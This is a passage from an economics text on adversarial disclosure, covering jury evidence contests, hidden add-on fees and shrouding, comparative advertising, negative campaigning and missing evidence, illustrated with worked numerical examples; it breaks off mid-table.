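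To correct the imbalance by subsidising the side with higher costs, a court would need to know how many tests or experts each party had paid for, which the parties have strong reasons to misreport. Making the loser pay the winner's costs is a worse remedy because, as Gong and McAfee show, it raises the stakes and tilts the result towards whoever has the stronger case. If the loser had to reimburse half of the winner's costs, the builder's chance of winning his whole claim would rise from 70 to 77 percent, and the two sides would spend about 64 instead of 42. As reimbursement approaches the full amount, the supplier stops producing evidence and the builder wins for certain. Farmer and Pecorino add that such a rule may worsen the effects of a strong jury bias.

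### How much depends on counting

The cancellation is exact for a jury that counts items and awards in proportion. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) model a more general audience, which also judges solely by the evidence the contestants produce, and find that its choice depends on the truth, its own biases, and how much each side spends. Their later chapter, *Contested Persuasion*, gives a formula in which the strength of the case depends on the ratio of the two sides' evidence, raised to some power. The tile jury is the special case where that power is 1 and there is no bias. If the jury's impression grows only with the square root of the number of tiles, the builder's award drops to 60. If its impression grows faster than the number of tiles, the award can exceed 70.

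Prior beliefs also work differently in Skaperdas and Vaidya's formula. Their decision maker is choosing which of two claims is right, so she multiplies her prior odds by the strength of the evidence. If she first thinks the builder is twice as likely to be right as the supplier, and then sees evidence in the ratio of 7 to 3, her odds become 14 to 3, or 82 percent in the builder's favor. Her prior remains a factor in the result however much evidence she sees. Froeb and Kobayashi's result therefore depends largely on the jury estimating a proportion, because a prior belief then counts as a few extra observations.

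When the court averages the two sides' most extreme estimates, the exaggerations cancel out only if the evidence is suitably symmetrical. Daughety and Reinganum give an example in which most experts' estimates are low and a few are very high, but the average estimate is correct. True damages are 50, and both sides face the same costs. If each expert costs 1, the plaintiff keeps looking until he finds one of the rare huge estimates, and the average award is 109. If each expert costs 10, the average award is 59, and at 20 it is 45. The defendant cannot match the plaintiff's exaggeration because no estimate goes below zero. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence with one that takes a neutral average, and find that neither is always better.

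The cost of finding evidence must also depend on the truth. In the tile contest, the jury learns that most tiles are faulty only because faulty tiles cost the builder less to find than sound ones cost the supplier. In Botelho's game, litigants pay for each item they sample, up to two, and choose how many to report as defective, so a favourable report costs the same whatever the facts. Her court may choose whose evidence to use, and it relies on the party that confirms its prior. It ends up estimating the defective share at 17, 50 or 83 percent depending on that prior, regardless of whether the true share is 20, 50 or 80 percent. Botelho takes this as a sign that the earlier result is fragile, but her game is not a close test of it. The prior in her example is worth ten observations, which two items of evidence would struggle to shift even if both were honest.

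Cancellation also does not carry over easily to arguments about what the evidence means. In Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), *Adversarial Decision-Making*, everyone has the same evidence, and each litigant proposes an explanation of it that implies a figure for damages. If the court could always tell which explanation was more likely, both sides would have to offer the most likely one, because the other side could beat any exaggeration. If the court sometimes gets this wrong, both sides have a reason to exaggerate. They may not exaggerate equally, and when they don't, the average award favours the party with the more extreme and less likely explanation. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at judging which explanation is more likely, or as evidence accumulates.

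## Why rival firms may leave customers uninformed

In court, a builder and his supplier want opposite things from the jury, so each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. Rival firms may seem to have the same incentive, since a cheaper bank should be able to win customers by telling them about the overdraft fees another bank hides. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about manufacturers that overcharge for supplies and repairs once a customer has bought their machine. He expected a rival to charge more for the machine and less for supplies and repairs, and to tell buyers that its overall price was no higher.

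Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, found conditions under which no rival would inform customers, even when advertising is free and many firms compete. They study shrouding, the practice of leaving customers unaware of a price or product feature that matters to them. For example, printer makers advertise cheap printers but not the price of ink. In a survey that Gabaix and Laibson cite, only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

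### The honest hotel

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the problem with a hotel. In a version of their example with two kinds of guest, a room costs the hotel 100 to supply. The hotel charges unprepared guests another 40 for parking, phone calls and room service, which cost it nothing to provide. Guests would refuse to pay more than 40 for these extras. A guest who plans ahead can avoid them by bringing a mobile phone and coming by taxi, an effort she would pay 10 to avoid. Three quarters of guests are naive, meaning that they compare room prices and do not think about extras until they arrive. The rest are sophisticated, meaning that they assume hidden prices are high and plan around them.

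Every hotel hides the price of its extras and sets it at 40, since a lower hidden price would not attract guests. Extras therefore bring in 0.75 × 40 = 30 per guest on average. Hotels compete for this money by cutting the room price, which guests can see, until it reaches 70 and hotels just break even.

| | Room | Extras, or effort to avoid them | Total cost to the guest | Hotel's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
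| Naive guest at a shrouding hotel | 70 | 40 | 110 | 10 |
| Sophisticated guest at a shrouding hotel | 70 | 10 | 80 | −30 |
| Any guest at an honest hotel | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a rival hotel charges 100 for a room, includes the extras for free, and tells every traveller what the other hotels charge for theirs. A naive guest learns that her stay at a shrouding hotel would have cost 110, which is more than the rival charges. But she also learns that she can stay there for 80 by avoiding the extras, so she books there and brings her own phone, and the rival stays empty. To win her, the rival would have to cut the total price of a stay to 80 and lose 20 on every guest.

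A smaller campaign would also lose money. If the advertisements reached only half the naive guests, the naive share would fall from 75 to 37.5 percent, and the average income from extras would fall from 30 to 15. A hotel that still charged 70 for a room would then lose 15 per guest. Educating a guest makes her less profitable to every hotel, including the one that educated her, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing." The shrouding hotels also cannot turn away the sophisticated guests, on whom they lose 30 each, because they cannot tell them apart from the naive ones at booking.

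The general condition comes from the same comparison. Let *c* be the cost of a room, *h* the highest price a hotel can charge for extras, *e* the effort of avoiding them, and α the share of guests who are naive. A shrouding hotel charges *c* − α*h* for a room. An informed guest therefore pays *c* − α*h* + *e* there, including her effort, and *c* at an honest hotel. She prefers the shrouding hotel if

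α*h* > *e*, or equivalently α > *e*/*h*.

This is the threshold in Gabaix and Laibson's main proposition. Here it is 10/40, so shrouding can survive as long as more than a quarter of guests are naive. If only a fifth were naive, the extras would subsidise each room by 8, and an informed guest would pay 92 + 10 = 102 at a shrouding hotel. She would choose the honest hotel instead, as Shapiro predicted. Hotels would then advertise their extras, charging 90 for a room and 10 for the extras, just low enough that guests would buy them. The threshold does not depend on the number of hotels, so adding more would not make any of them more honest.

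Milgrom and Roberts's argument requires parties with opposed interests over what the decision maker believes. The hotels compete for the guest's custom, but none of them gains if she starts to think about the extras. Her mistake costs her 30, and no rival can win that money by correcting her, because competition has already forced the hotels to pass it on to other guests through cheaper rooms. Sophisticated guests have no reason to warn her either, since they pay 80 now and would pay 100 if everyone knew what they know.

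### Products that would not sell honestly

In the hotel example, every guest still wants a room after learning about the extras, but in other markets an educated customer may decide to buy nothing. Gabaix and Laibson calculate that someone who prints ten pages a day at 10 cents a page will spend $1,460 in four years. A buyer who knew that total might not buy a printer at all, so a firm that told her could lose the sale.

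Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, make this the centre of their theory. In their basic model, customers see an upfront price but ignore an additional price that they will pay later. Any firm can reveal every firm's additional price to all customers at no cost. The upfront price cannot fall below some floor, so firms cannot return all of the hidden income to customers by cutting that price, as hotels do with rooms. Heidhues and colleagues apply the model to mutual funds. American law stops a fund from favouring new investors at the expense of existing ones, so it cannot pay people to join, which sets the floor on the joining fee at zero.

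Suppose a fund charges nothing to join but takes 80 in management fees that naive investors overlook. The fund is worth 55 to each investor and costs 40 per investor to run. If every firm keeps quiet about the fees, the firms share a profit of 40 per investor. A firm that reveals the fees can attract every investor by charging 55, but it then earns 15 on each.

With two equal firms, each earns 20 per investor in the market by staying silent, so neither reveals the fees. With three, each earns only 13.3 by staying silent and would rather reveal the fees. Competition then brings the total price down to 40. In this case, having more firms does make the market more honest, because each firm has a smaller share of the profit from deception and so less to lose by ending it.

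But if the fund is worth only 35 to investors, a firm that revealed the fees could not charge enough to cover its costs of 40, so no firm will reveal them, however many firms there are. Deceiving customers is therefore safer for firms when the product is worse.

A better product elsewhere in the market can have the same effect. Suppose investors can also buy an index fund, which tracks the market. It is worth 60 to them and costs 40 to run, and because everyone understands its fees, competition keeps its price at 40. Sophisticated investors buy it and gain 20. Naive investors buy the fund with the hidden fees because they think they can get something worth 55 for nothing. A firm that explained those fees would have to cut its total charge to 35 to match the index fund, and would lose 5 on each investor. Three firms would have been enough to bring out the truth if there were no index fund,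 but now no number of firms is enough.

A firm that educated investors to sell them the index fund at a price of 40 would earn nothing from doing so. But a firm with a cost advantage, able to run an index fund for 37, would earn 3 on every investor it converts. It gains by revealing the fees unless it has more than 7.5 percent of the market for the other fund (7.5 percent of 40 is 3). Heidhues and colleagues mention that Vanguard, which specialises in index funds, makes some effort to educate investors. They expect such efforts to stay limited if the firm's cost advantage is small and reaching more people is expensive.

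Their model also suggests that if many firms sell a product at a profit and none of them explains its fees, the product is probably worse than something else on the market. If it were better than the alternatives, a firm with few customers could profit by explaining the fees and charging less.

### When a firm can only speak for itself

Firms use hidden fees to exploit customers who overlook part of the price. Other customers know that quality matters but infer too little from a firm's silence about it, just as the naive arbiter infers nothing from a plaintiff's silence. *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) models a market in which two firms sell to a mix of buyers. Each firm knows the quality of both products but can prove only its own. Some buyers are sophisticated, and the rest assume that a silent firm's product has average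 quality.

Suppose good products are worth 100 to any buyer and bad ones are worth nothing. Sixty percent of products are good, and all cost nothing to make. If one firm has a good product and the other a bad one, the first firm proves its product's quality and the second stays silent. Sophisticated buyers infer that the silent firm's product is bad, but naive buyers think it is worth 60, the average value of all products.

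The bad firm can cut its price almost to zero, so the good firm can be sure of winning the naive buyers only if it charges 40 or less. It can instead charge 100 and sell only to sophisticated buyers. If 70 percent of buyers are naive, the good firm earns an average of 40 per buyer in the market at the low price and 30 at the high price. It therefore charges 40, and everyone buys the good product.

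If only 20 percent of buyers are naive, the good firm earns 80 at the high price and still earns 40 at the low price, so it concentrates on the sophisticated buyers. Ispano and Schwardmann show that both firms then vary their prices unpredictably, the good firm between 80 and 100 and the bad firm between 40 and 60. With these numbers, their formula implies that naive buyers buy the worthless product about 82 percent of the time.

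Naive buyers are therefore safer when there are more of them, the opposite of what happens with the hotels. A campaign that cut their share from 70 to 20 percent would raise the price of the good product from 40 to at least 80, and most of the remaining naive buyers would buy a worthless product. If the campaign reached everyone, all buyers would choose the good product but pay its full value of 100.

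Competition gives naive buyers some protection. A single firm with a bad product would charge them 60. Two firms with bad products would both stay silent, but naive buyers would see no difference between them, so the firms would undercut each other until the price reached zero. Ispano and Schwardmann nevertheless conclude that neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated buyers necessarily protects naive ones.

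Unlike the hotels, these two firms have opposing interests in what customers believe. The good firm would gain by showing that its rival's product is worthless, because it could then sell to everyone at 100. But it lacks the proof that Milgrom and Roberts assumed each advocate would have. Ispano and Schwardmann say that the good firm in their model would always want to run comparative advertising if doing so could correct naive buyers' beliefs.

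### When firms do inform customers

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, one honest hotel educates as many guests as ten would. Wenzel (2014), in *Consumer Myopia, Competition and the Incentives to Unshroud Add-on Information*, assumes instead that some customers miss or ignore a single warning, so the number of firms matters because each additional honest firm educates a few more customers.

Suppose there are six hotels, and each honest one informs a fifth of the guests who would otherwise remain naive. If five of them advertise honestly, the naive share falls from 75 percent to 0.75 × 0.8⁵, or about 24.6 percent. This is below the threshold of 25 percent, so the sixth hotel also does better by being honest. With only five hotels, four honest ones would leave the naive share at about 31 percent, and the fifth would go back to hiding its prices.

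It is therefore stable for all six hotels to be open about their prices, but it is also stable for all six to hide them, because the first to advertise honestly gains nothing. Wenzel argues that firms are more likely to settle on openness as their number grows. An open hotel can count on earning 10 from each guest's extras, whereas a silent one earns less with each rival that starts to advertise. The cost of advertising limits this effect, because in a crowded market each firm may earn too little to pay for a campaign.

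Firms may also differ in what the extras cost them. Wenzel (2015), in *Partial shrouding in asymmetric markets*, found that firms with low costs may reveal their prices while firms with high costs hide theirs. In such a market, the firms that reveal their prices would also charge less for the basic product.

Whether firms inform customers also depends on the kind of information. Heidhues and colleagues show that if customers are unaware of an extra they would happily pay for, firms will always tell them about it, because it makes the product more attractive. Gabaix and Laibson note that firms also advertise extras when customers have different tastes and need to find the product that suits them. Customers can therefore have plenty of accurate information about products and still not know about the costs that would put them off.

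Someone outside the market can supply the information that firms leave out. Gabaix and Laibson mention magazines such as *Consumer Reports*, which don't make their money from selling hotel rooms. But non-profit organisations often lack money, and commercial advisers have interests of their own. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend active investing, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazine. A customer who can't tell a good adviser from a bad one still doesn't know whom to trust.

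Customers also learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer bank fees the longer they have held an account. They expect the hidden price of any extra to fall as people learn about it, while firms invent new extras and new customers arrive.

### How sellers behave in experiments

Normann and Wenzel (2019), in *Shrouding add-on information*, tested the effect of competition directly. Laboratory participants played firms that sold a basic product with an extra. They set the basic price and could take an action that had the same effect as shrouding the extra. The game had one stable outcome in which every firm shrouded and another in which none did. Markets with two firms were often shrouded, but markets with four were not. This fits Wenzel's argument that silence is riskier when there are more firms.

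Shrouding also helped pairs of firms keep the basic price high. When the same two firms met repeatedly, they did not shroud more often, but each could threaten to reveal the extra if the other cut its price. This threat helped them collude, even though the power to inform customers should protect customers.

Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017), in *Choosing not to compete*, studied a related practice: firms present similar products in different ways so that customers struggle to compare them. One firm might price by the pound and another by the kilogram. The researchers divided 300 participants into markets of three firms, each selling to 300 computer-simulated buyers. Each firm was the favourite of 100 buyers, who would pay a little more for its product. Two of the firms could choose between their own format and the third firm's. If products shared a format, "savvy" buyers chose the cheapest, while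 other buyers stuck with their favourite unless a rival was much cheaper.

Sessions differed in the share of savvy buyers, which was 0, 10 or 20 percent, and in whether firms could see one another's past prices, formats and profits. When they could, average profit per firm in each round was about 186 units without savvy buyers and about 25 units higher with 20 percent. When firms saw only their own results, profit was about 176 units without savvy buyers and 12 units lower with 20 percent.

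Crosetto and Gaudeul attribute the difference to the threat of a price war, which savvy buyers make more damaging once products share a format. Firms that can watch each other therefore have more reason to avoid a price war, and they do so by keeping their products hard to compare. Firms that can't see what their rivals are doing find this harder to sustain, and they adopted the common format about 9 percentage points more often.

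The buyers in the experiment were computer programs, so it is evidence about how sellers behave but not about how easily such formats confuse real people. The share of savvy buyers also never went above 20 percent, and in the model, a large enough share would make cooperation between firms harder.

Crosetto and Gaudeul review earlier experiments with human buyers, which had mixed results. Kalaycı and Potters found that sellers of needlessly complicated products charged more when the buyers were people than when they were computers programmed to choose the best offer. In a follow-up by Kalaycı, buyers seemed to learn that complicated products were expensive, which put pressure on sellers. In one experiment, markets with more firms had more complicated products and higher prices, but in another, adding firms did not make offers more complicated. These studies do not contradict Normann and Wenzel,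 because they concern complexity rather than hidden fees, but they make it harder to generalise from a comparison of two firms with four.

### Evidence from real markets

Real firms often stay silent even when disclosure would cost them very little. Ispano and Schwardmann cite Mathios, who found that makers of salad dressing left the fat content off the label if it was high enough. They also cite Brown, Camerer and Lovallo on films that studios release without first showing them to critics. Audiences seem to systematically overestimate these films, even though rival studios compete for the same audiences on the same weekends.

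Sellers may profit from a charge that customers tend to overlook, even if hiding the charge is not profitable. Gabaix and Laibson cite Hossain and Morgan's field experiments on eBay auctions, where buyers responded less to shipping charges than to the direct price, so a seller could gain by moving part of the price into shipping. But Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010) found that concealing shipping charges did not raise sellers' revenue and sometimes lowered it.

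Evidence on profits is also ambiguous. Heidhues and colleagues cite a study of a large German bank that earned €2,560 a year from the average customer's securities trades, or 2.4 percent of the average portfolio. They think this is well above the bank's cost of serving a customer. But high profits alone do not show whether rivals stayed silent because educating customers would have been unprofitable. Surveys of customers have a similar limitation, since people may not know a price simply because it is hard to find, even if no one chose to hide it.

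Researchers can better identify the cause by supplying the missing information themselves. In an experiment that Gabaix and Laibson cite, Choi, Madrian and Laibson gave business students a choice of mutual funds. The students avoided funds with high management fees only when the researchers pointed out the fees. A rival fund company could have given them the same information, but if Heidhues and colleagues are right, it would usually have gained nothing by doing so.

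## Attack advertising as disclosure by a rival

Some companies publicise what their competitors leave out. Advil, a painkiller brand, claims to be faster and stronger than Tylenol, and the sandwich chain Subway has claimed its food is healthier than McDonald's. Economists call this comparative advertising. Politicians do much the same when they campaign on an opponent's voting record.

A rival's attack can give customers unflattering facts that a firm leaves out of its own advertising, just as the defendant supplies the low damages figures that the plaintiff hides. But the attack counts as disclosure only if somebody can check it. "Our tablets work ten minutes faster than theirs" can be checked, whereas "Their tablets are rubbish" is disparagement that any firm can use against any competitor, whether or not it is true.

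### Describing a competitor's product

Anderson and Renault (2009), in *Comparative Advertising*, study advertising that is truthful, costs nothing, and describes features on which tastes differ, such as the firmness of a mattress. Suppose two companies sell mattresses that cost nothing to make, and every customer will buy one. Everyone knows that the leader's mattress is better by an amount worth 270. How well each mattress suits a particular customer changes its value to her by between −50 and +50, with every amount equally likely. She cannot tell how well a mattress suits her unless one of the companies describes it.

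| Mattresses that customers know about | Leader's price | Smaller firm's price | Smaller firm's share | Leader's profit per customer in the market | Smaller firm's profit per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 270 | 0 | 0% | 270 | 0 |
| One | 220 | 0 | 0% | 220 | 0 |
| Both | 230 | 20 | 8% | 212 | 1.6 |

If the smaller firm describes only its own mattress, the leader cuts its price by 50 to keep even the customer who likes the rival's mattress most. The smaller firm still sells nothing, so it has no reason to advertise. If it can describe both mattresses, some customers learn that the leader's mattress suits them badly and the smaller firm's suits them well. The leader would have to cut its price to 170 to keep every customer, and keeping the last 8 percent isn't worth that cut. The smaller firm therefore describes both mattresses, while the leader would prefer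 that customers knew about neither.

Customers gain about 41 each on average, mostly because the leader charges less. But the leader loses 58, so the total benefit to customers and firms falls by about 16. Some customers now buy a mattress that is worth 270 less to the average person, and a better fit can make up for at most 100 of that.

When two firms are about equally strong, Anderson and Renault find that each willingly describes its own product, and comparative advertising adds nothing. Even when it does add something, it doesn't always help customers. In another of their examples, for some middling quality gaps, customers would be better off if the smaller firm could describe only its own product. *Horizontal Product Differentiation*, a theoretical paper on the same kind of feature, reaches a stronger result about disclosure. It finds that all the product information almost always comes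 out if firms can describe each other's products and announce their prices at the same time.

Anderson and Renault's result requires little scepticism from customers. A feature that puts off one customer attracts another, so silence is not a sign of bad news, and a customer is right to expect an undescribed mattress to be a roughly average match for her. But she has to know the quality gap. If she does not, the result depends on her being sceptical when a firm keeps quiet about its quality.

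### Saying which product is better

Emons and Fluet (2012), in *Non-comparative versus Comparative Advertising of Quality*, study features that everyone values and assume that advertising costs money. One of their examples is a mobile phone's camera. Suppose camera quality runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and both firms know the quality of both cameras. A perceived lead of 20 points wins a firm just enough extra customers to cover the cost of an advertisement.

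If firms can describe only their own cameras, a firm advertises when its camera's quality is 40 or more. Customers correctly infer that a silent firm's camera has a quality below 40, and estimate it at 20. If firms can instead state the difference in quality between the two cameras, the better firm does so whenever the difference is at least 20.

| Quality of the two cameras | If firms can describe only their own | If firms can state the gap |
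|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | Both advertise, and they split the market | Neither advertises, and they split the market |
| 90 and 30 | The better firm advertises, and customers think it leads by 70 | The better firm reveals its lead of 60 |
| 35 and 5 | Neither advertises, and customers think the cameras are equal | The better firm reveals its lead of 30 |

Comparison usually gives customers better information for less money. Emons and Fluet also find that once firms can compare, they stop advertising their own quality alone. If a firm could have stated its lead but didn't, customers would conclude that the lead was small.

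If naive customers assume that any camera they have heard nothing about has a quality of 50, a firm with a 90 can advertise only its own figure and seem to lead by 40, even if its rival has an 80. The rival then gains by advertising too, since cutting the apparent gap from 40 to 10 is worth more than the advertisement costs. Customers learn the truth, but both firms have paid for advertisements. In general, the right to compare protects naive customers from false impressions of more than 20 points, because the firm hurt by one gains more from correcting it than the advertisement costs, but smaller errors can persist.

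Emons and Fluet also consider firms that cannot prove their quality and make expensive, exaggerated claims instead. Their customers know how much each firm exaggerates, so they can work out the true quality. Customers who took the claims literally would overrate the product.

### Claims that a competitor can take to court

A new company can simply assert that its product is as good as the market leader's. Barigozzi, Garella and Peitz (2009), in *With a Little Help from My Enemy*, explain that customers might believe this because the comparison gives the leader grounds to sue if the claim is false.

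Suppose a newcomer gains 50 if customers think its product is good. If a court finds that the product is bad, the newcomer pays 60 in damages and 10 in legal costs. The leader tests the product, detects a bad one three times in four, and sues only when it does. A newcomer that knows its product is bad would expect to lose three quarters of 70, or 52.5, if it claimed otherwise, so it keeps quiet. Now suppose a newcomer's own tests were favourable, and favourable results are right five times in six. It expects to lose only one sixth of 52.5, or 8.75, so it makes the claim, and customers can infer that the product is probably good. A general advertisement with no checkable claim would cost both kinds of newcomer the same, so customers could learn nothing from it.

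The leader would prefer to promise never to sue, because customers would then have no reason to believe newcomers. Barigozzi and colleagues point out that a newcomer's claim is credible only because the leader cannot make such a promise. The court must also be accurate, and the damages must be high enough to deter false claims but not so high that they discourage true ones.

A customer who believes every comparison of this kind does fairly well, because firms that know their products are bad don't dare make them. She needs more sophistication to think less of a newcomer that makes no comparison, or to ignore a boast too vague for a court to test. Barigozzi and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators may have to be more active where customers take vague boasts seriously.

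The law has to make this kind of challenge possible. In the United States, a 1979 Federal Trade Commission policy encourages advertisers to name competitors, and allows them to disparage those competitors, provided that the advertisement is truthful and clear. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents either firm's products in advertisements. Barigozzi and colleagues describe a 1986 case in which the removals firm U-Haul won $40 million from Jartran, half of it as punishment. It is hard to prove that an advertisement misled anyone, but the court ruled that it would presume people were misled if a firm had spent substantial sums on a false advertisement.

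Many European countries banned comparative advertising until the late 1990s. A 1997 directive made it legal across the European Union, and Directive 2006/114/EC now sets the conditions. The advertisement must not mislead, and it must objectively compare material, relevant, verifiable and representative features of products that meet the same need. Courts can require an advertiser to prove its factual claims and treat them as inaccurate if it does not. Unlike the American policy, the directive forbids advertisers to denigrate a competitor. In *Comparative Advertising and Competition Policy*, Barigozzi and Peitz regard such rules and their enforcement as essential, because a comparison informs customers only if it is credible.

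These rules do more to stop false statements than one-sided ones. Another chain, Quiznos, responded to Subway's claim about health by advertising that its own sandwiches contained more meat and cheese. Both claims could be true, but neither chain mentioned the other's advantage. Anderson and Renault note that real comparisons usually focus on a single feature, which the advertiser may have chosen strategically. European rules address this by requiring that the features be representative, but a court still has to decide which features are.

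### The painkiller wars

The most detailed field evidence comes from American television advertisements for painkillers. *Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) draws on more than four thousand advertisements from 2001 to 2005, which one of the researchers watched to record the brands each one attacked. Six brands spent about $483 million on comparative advertising over 58 months, two thirds of it attacking Tylenol, the market leader. Advil spent $160 million and Aleve $132 million on attacking Tylenol, and both did so every month. Tylenol spent less than a fifth of its own advertising budget on comparisons.

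This broadly fits Anderson and Renault's prediction that smaller firms attack the leader, although Advil and Aleve were not much smaller than Tylenol, with 24 and 22 percent of branded sales against its 31 percent. It fits Emons and Fluet's prediction less well, since they expect only the better firm to advertise, and all six brands made comparisons. Emons and Fluet suggest that painkillers differ in several ways, so each brand can be better at something. Advil, for instance, may be stronger than Tylenol but harsher on the stomach.

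Anderson and colleagues estimate how an attack affects each brand's profits by assuming that every brand chose its advertising to maximise its own profits. Under this assumption, an additional dollar spent on an attack brings the attacker about a dollar, roughly 60 cents from improving its own image and 40 cents from damaging the target's. The target loses much more. For example, an extra dollar that Advil spends against Tylenol costs Tylenol about $1.91, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $1.33 to $2.35. Some other estimates are far less precise, especially for brands that rarely attacked each other.

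Much of the business that an attacked brand loses doesn't go to the attacker. If Tylenol lost 100 customers, only about 12 would move to Advil, Aleve or Bayer. The other 88 would buy another brand or a generic, or stop buying painkillers. An attack can shrink the market for all the established brands and help a competitor that paid nothing for it. When Aleve spends an extra dollar against Tylenol, Advil gains about 33 cents. A company that exposes a rival's weakness may therefore collect only a small part of the benefit, and so have less reason to expose it than a defendant would in a two-party trial.

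Anderson and colleagues also simulated a ban on comparative advertising. Total advertising fell, but prices and sales hardly changed, which suggests that the attacks had largely offset one another. Every brand's profits rose, Tylenol's by nearly $2 million a month.

Customers may still have learned something from the advertisements. The estimates cover only an advertisement's effect on a brand's image, so they cannot separate accurate warnings from misleading ones. Emons and Fluet cite earlier work on the same industry, which found that comparative advertisements contained significantly more information than advertisements that only praised the brand itself.

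### Attacks in election campaigns

A candidate can easily prove that he has relevant experience, but he cannot prove that his past contains nothing embarrassing, because there are too many possibilities to rule out. An opponent needs only one embarrassing fact to prove the opposite. Polborn and Yi's *Informative Positive and Negative Campaigning* (2006) builds on this difference. Its candidates tell the truth and know all the facts, but each can tell voters only one, either his own strength or his opponent's flaw.

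Suppose each candidate has a strength and a flaw, each scored from 0 to 100 with every score equally likely, and the better candidate is the one with the higher value of strength minus flaw. Each candidate publicises either his own strength or his opponent's flaw, whichever has the higher score. If his strength is 60 and his opponent's flaw is 80, he attacks. A rational voter infers that the attacker's own strength is below 80 and estimates it at 40. If candidates could talk only about their own strengths, she would choose the better candidate three times in four. When they can also attack, she does so five times in six. She still makes mistakes because each candidate leaves out one fact.

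Polborn and Yi assume rational voters, but in this example a naive voter usually votes the same way. She treats every unmentioned score as 50, so the candidate who publicised the higher-scoring fact looks better to her, as he does to a rational voter. The two voters may disagree if both initially favour the same candidate, because the naive voter responds too little to the published facts.

Negative campaigning may matter more when voters have not thought about some of the issues. *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (Schipper and Woo, 2019) shows that when candidates can send different messages to different voters, the election turns out as if everyone knew all the issues and where the candidates stood on them. This result fails if candidates cannot target their messages or if voters cannot reason about the candidates' motives, but the paper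 finds that negative campaigning can restore it.

An attack can also change the subject. In Bhattacharya (2016), *Campaign Rhetoric and the Hide-&-Seek Game*, candidates' choices determine whom the public discusses. If one candidate promotes himself and the other attacks him, voters learn about the first but not about the attacker's own quality.

Evidence on what voters learn is weaker than the theory. Political Science Now's *Do Nasty Campaigns Mobilize* mentions studies suggesting that negative messages can improve people's knowledge of the issues. But an attack can change votes without informing anyone. *Negative Campaigning, Fundraising, and Voter Turnout* points out that a negative message may work because it contains more information or because its tone changes what people want.

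Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether attacks reduce turnout. Early work by Ansolabehere and colleagues suggested that negative campaigning could reduce it by as much as 5 percent, but Polborn and Yi cite three later studies of real campaigns in which negative campaigning may have increased turnout. They also report that voters almost always think less of a candidate after he attacks, while their opinion of his target sometimes improves. A candidate who knows something damaging about an opponent may therefore prefer to let someone else reveal it.

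## Missing, costly and falsified evidence

An opponent who wants to correct the decision maker may have no evidence, or presenting it may cost him more than he would gain. The other party may also be able to falsify evidence. In the damages dispute, even the naive arbiter, who awards 50 after silence, makes no mistakes when both parties hold free and conclusive proof. Any error below therefore comes from these problems with the evidence, not from a lack of opposition.

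### When proof is missing

Suppose records sometimes get lost, so that each party has proof of the damages only with probability *q*. The party that would gain by correcting the naive arbiter can then do so with probability *q*. If it has no proof, she awards 50, which is off by 25 on average. Her average error, counting overpayments and underpayments alike, is therefore 25(1 − *q*), or 5 when *q* is 0.8.

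A rational arbiter would also award 50, because silence is as likely to hide a high figure as a low one.

Scepticism matters more when one side is more likely to have proof. If the plaintiff always has it and the defendant has it half the time, the plaintiff proves every loss above 50, but the defendant proves only half of those below. In the remaining quarter of cases, the naive arbiter overpays by 25 on average, so her average error across all cases is 6.25, always in the plaintiff's favour. That is half of what she would overpay without a defendant. A rational arbiter would make no errors, because unravelling still works when the plaintiff is known to have proof.

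Usually neither party is certain to have proof. Let the plaintiff have it with probability *p* and the defendant with probability *q*. A rational arbiter chooses the award after silence, *a*, so that her overpayments and underpayments balance:

(1 − *p*)(100 − *a*)² = (1 − *q*)*a*².

If *p* is 90 percent and *q* is 50 percent, the rational arbiter awards about 31 after silence, and her average error is 4.8. The naive arbiter's average error is 7.5, mostly because she overpays. To do as well as the rational arbiter, the naive arbiter would need to know how often each side's records survive.

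### How a second party changes the meaning of silence

The defendant's presence also affects what the plaintiff chooses to prove. If the plaintiff appeared alone and offered no proof, a rational arbiter would award only 24. When both appear and neither offers proof, the defendant might be hiding evidence of a high loss, so the arbiter awards 31. The plaintiff then stops proving losses between 24 and 31. The arbiter learns of these losses only when the defendant has proof, which is half the time, rather than the nine times in ten she would with the plaintiff alone.

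Kartik and colleagues prove that whenever two opposed senders may each know the same fact, each discloses less than he would alone, even if disclosure is free. In this example, adding the defendant still reduces the arbiter's average error from 5.8 to 4.8. But if her decision depended mainly on telling apart figures between 24 and 31, she would be better off without him. The naive arbiter never faces this problem, because she awards 50 after silence whether or not the defendant takes part. The plaintiff therefore proves the same figures either way, and the defendant's evidence only adds to what the arbiter learns.

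Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013), in *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence*, study experts who may or may not know the facts. An informed expert can pretend to be ignorant but cannot misreport. In their model, the decision maker always prefers experts with extreme aims. The damages case suggests why, since a witness who wants the highest possible award will reveal any figure above 50 to the naive arbiter, while one who wants exactly 60 will reveal only figures between 50 and 70.

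They also find that better-informed experts don't always help the arbiter. Suppose the defendant has proof 90 percent of the time, and the plaintiff's chance of having it rises from 20 to 60 percent. A rational arbiter now finds the plaintiff's silence more suspicious and lowers her award after silence from 74 to 67. The plaintiff, rather than the defendant, now has a reason to prove figures between 67 and 74, but he has proof less often, so those figures are proved 60 percent of the time instead of 90. This effect also depends on the arbiter interpreting silence rationally.

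*On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) examines whether choosing two opposed experts is still better than choosing two who want the same thing when experts may be uninformed. The table applies this comparison to the damages case and gives the arbiter's average error when each of the two witnesses has proof half the time.

| When the witnesses have proof | Opposed witnesses, either arbiter | Both favour the plaintiff, rational arbiter | Both favour the plaintiff, naive arbiter |
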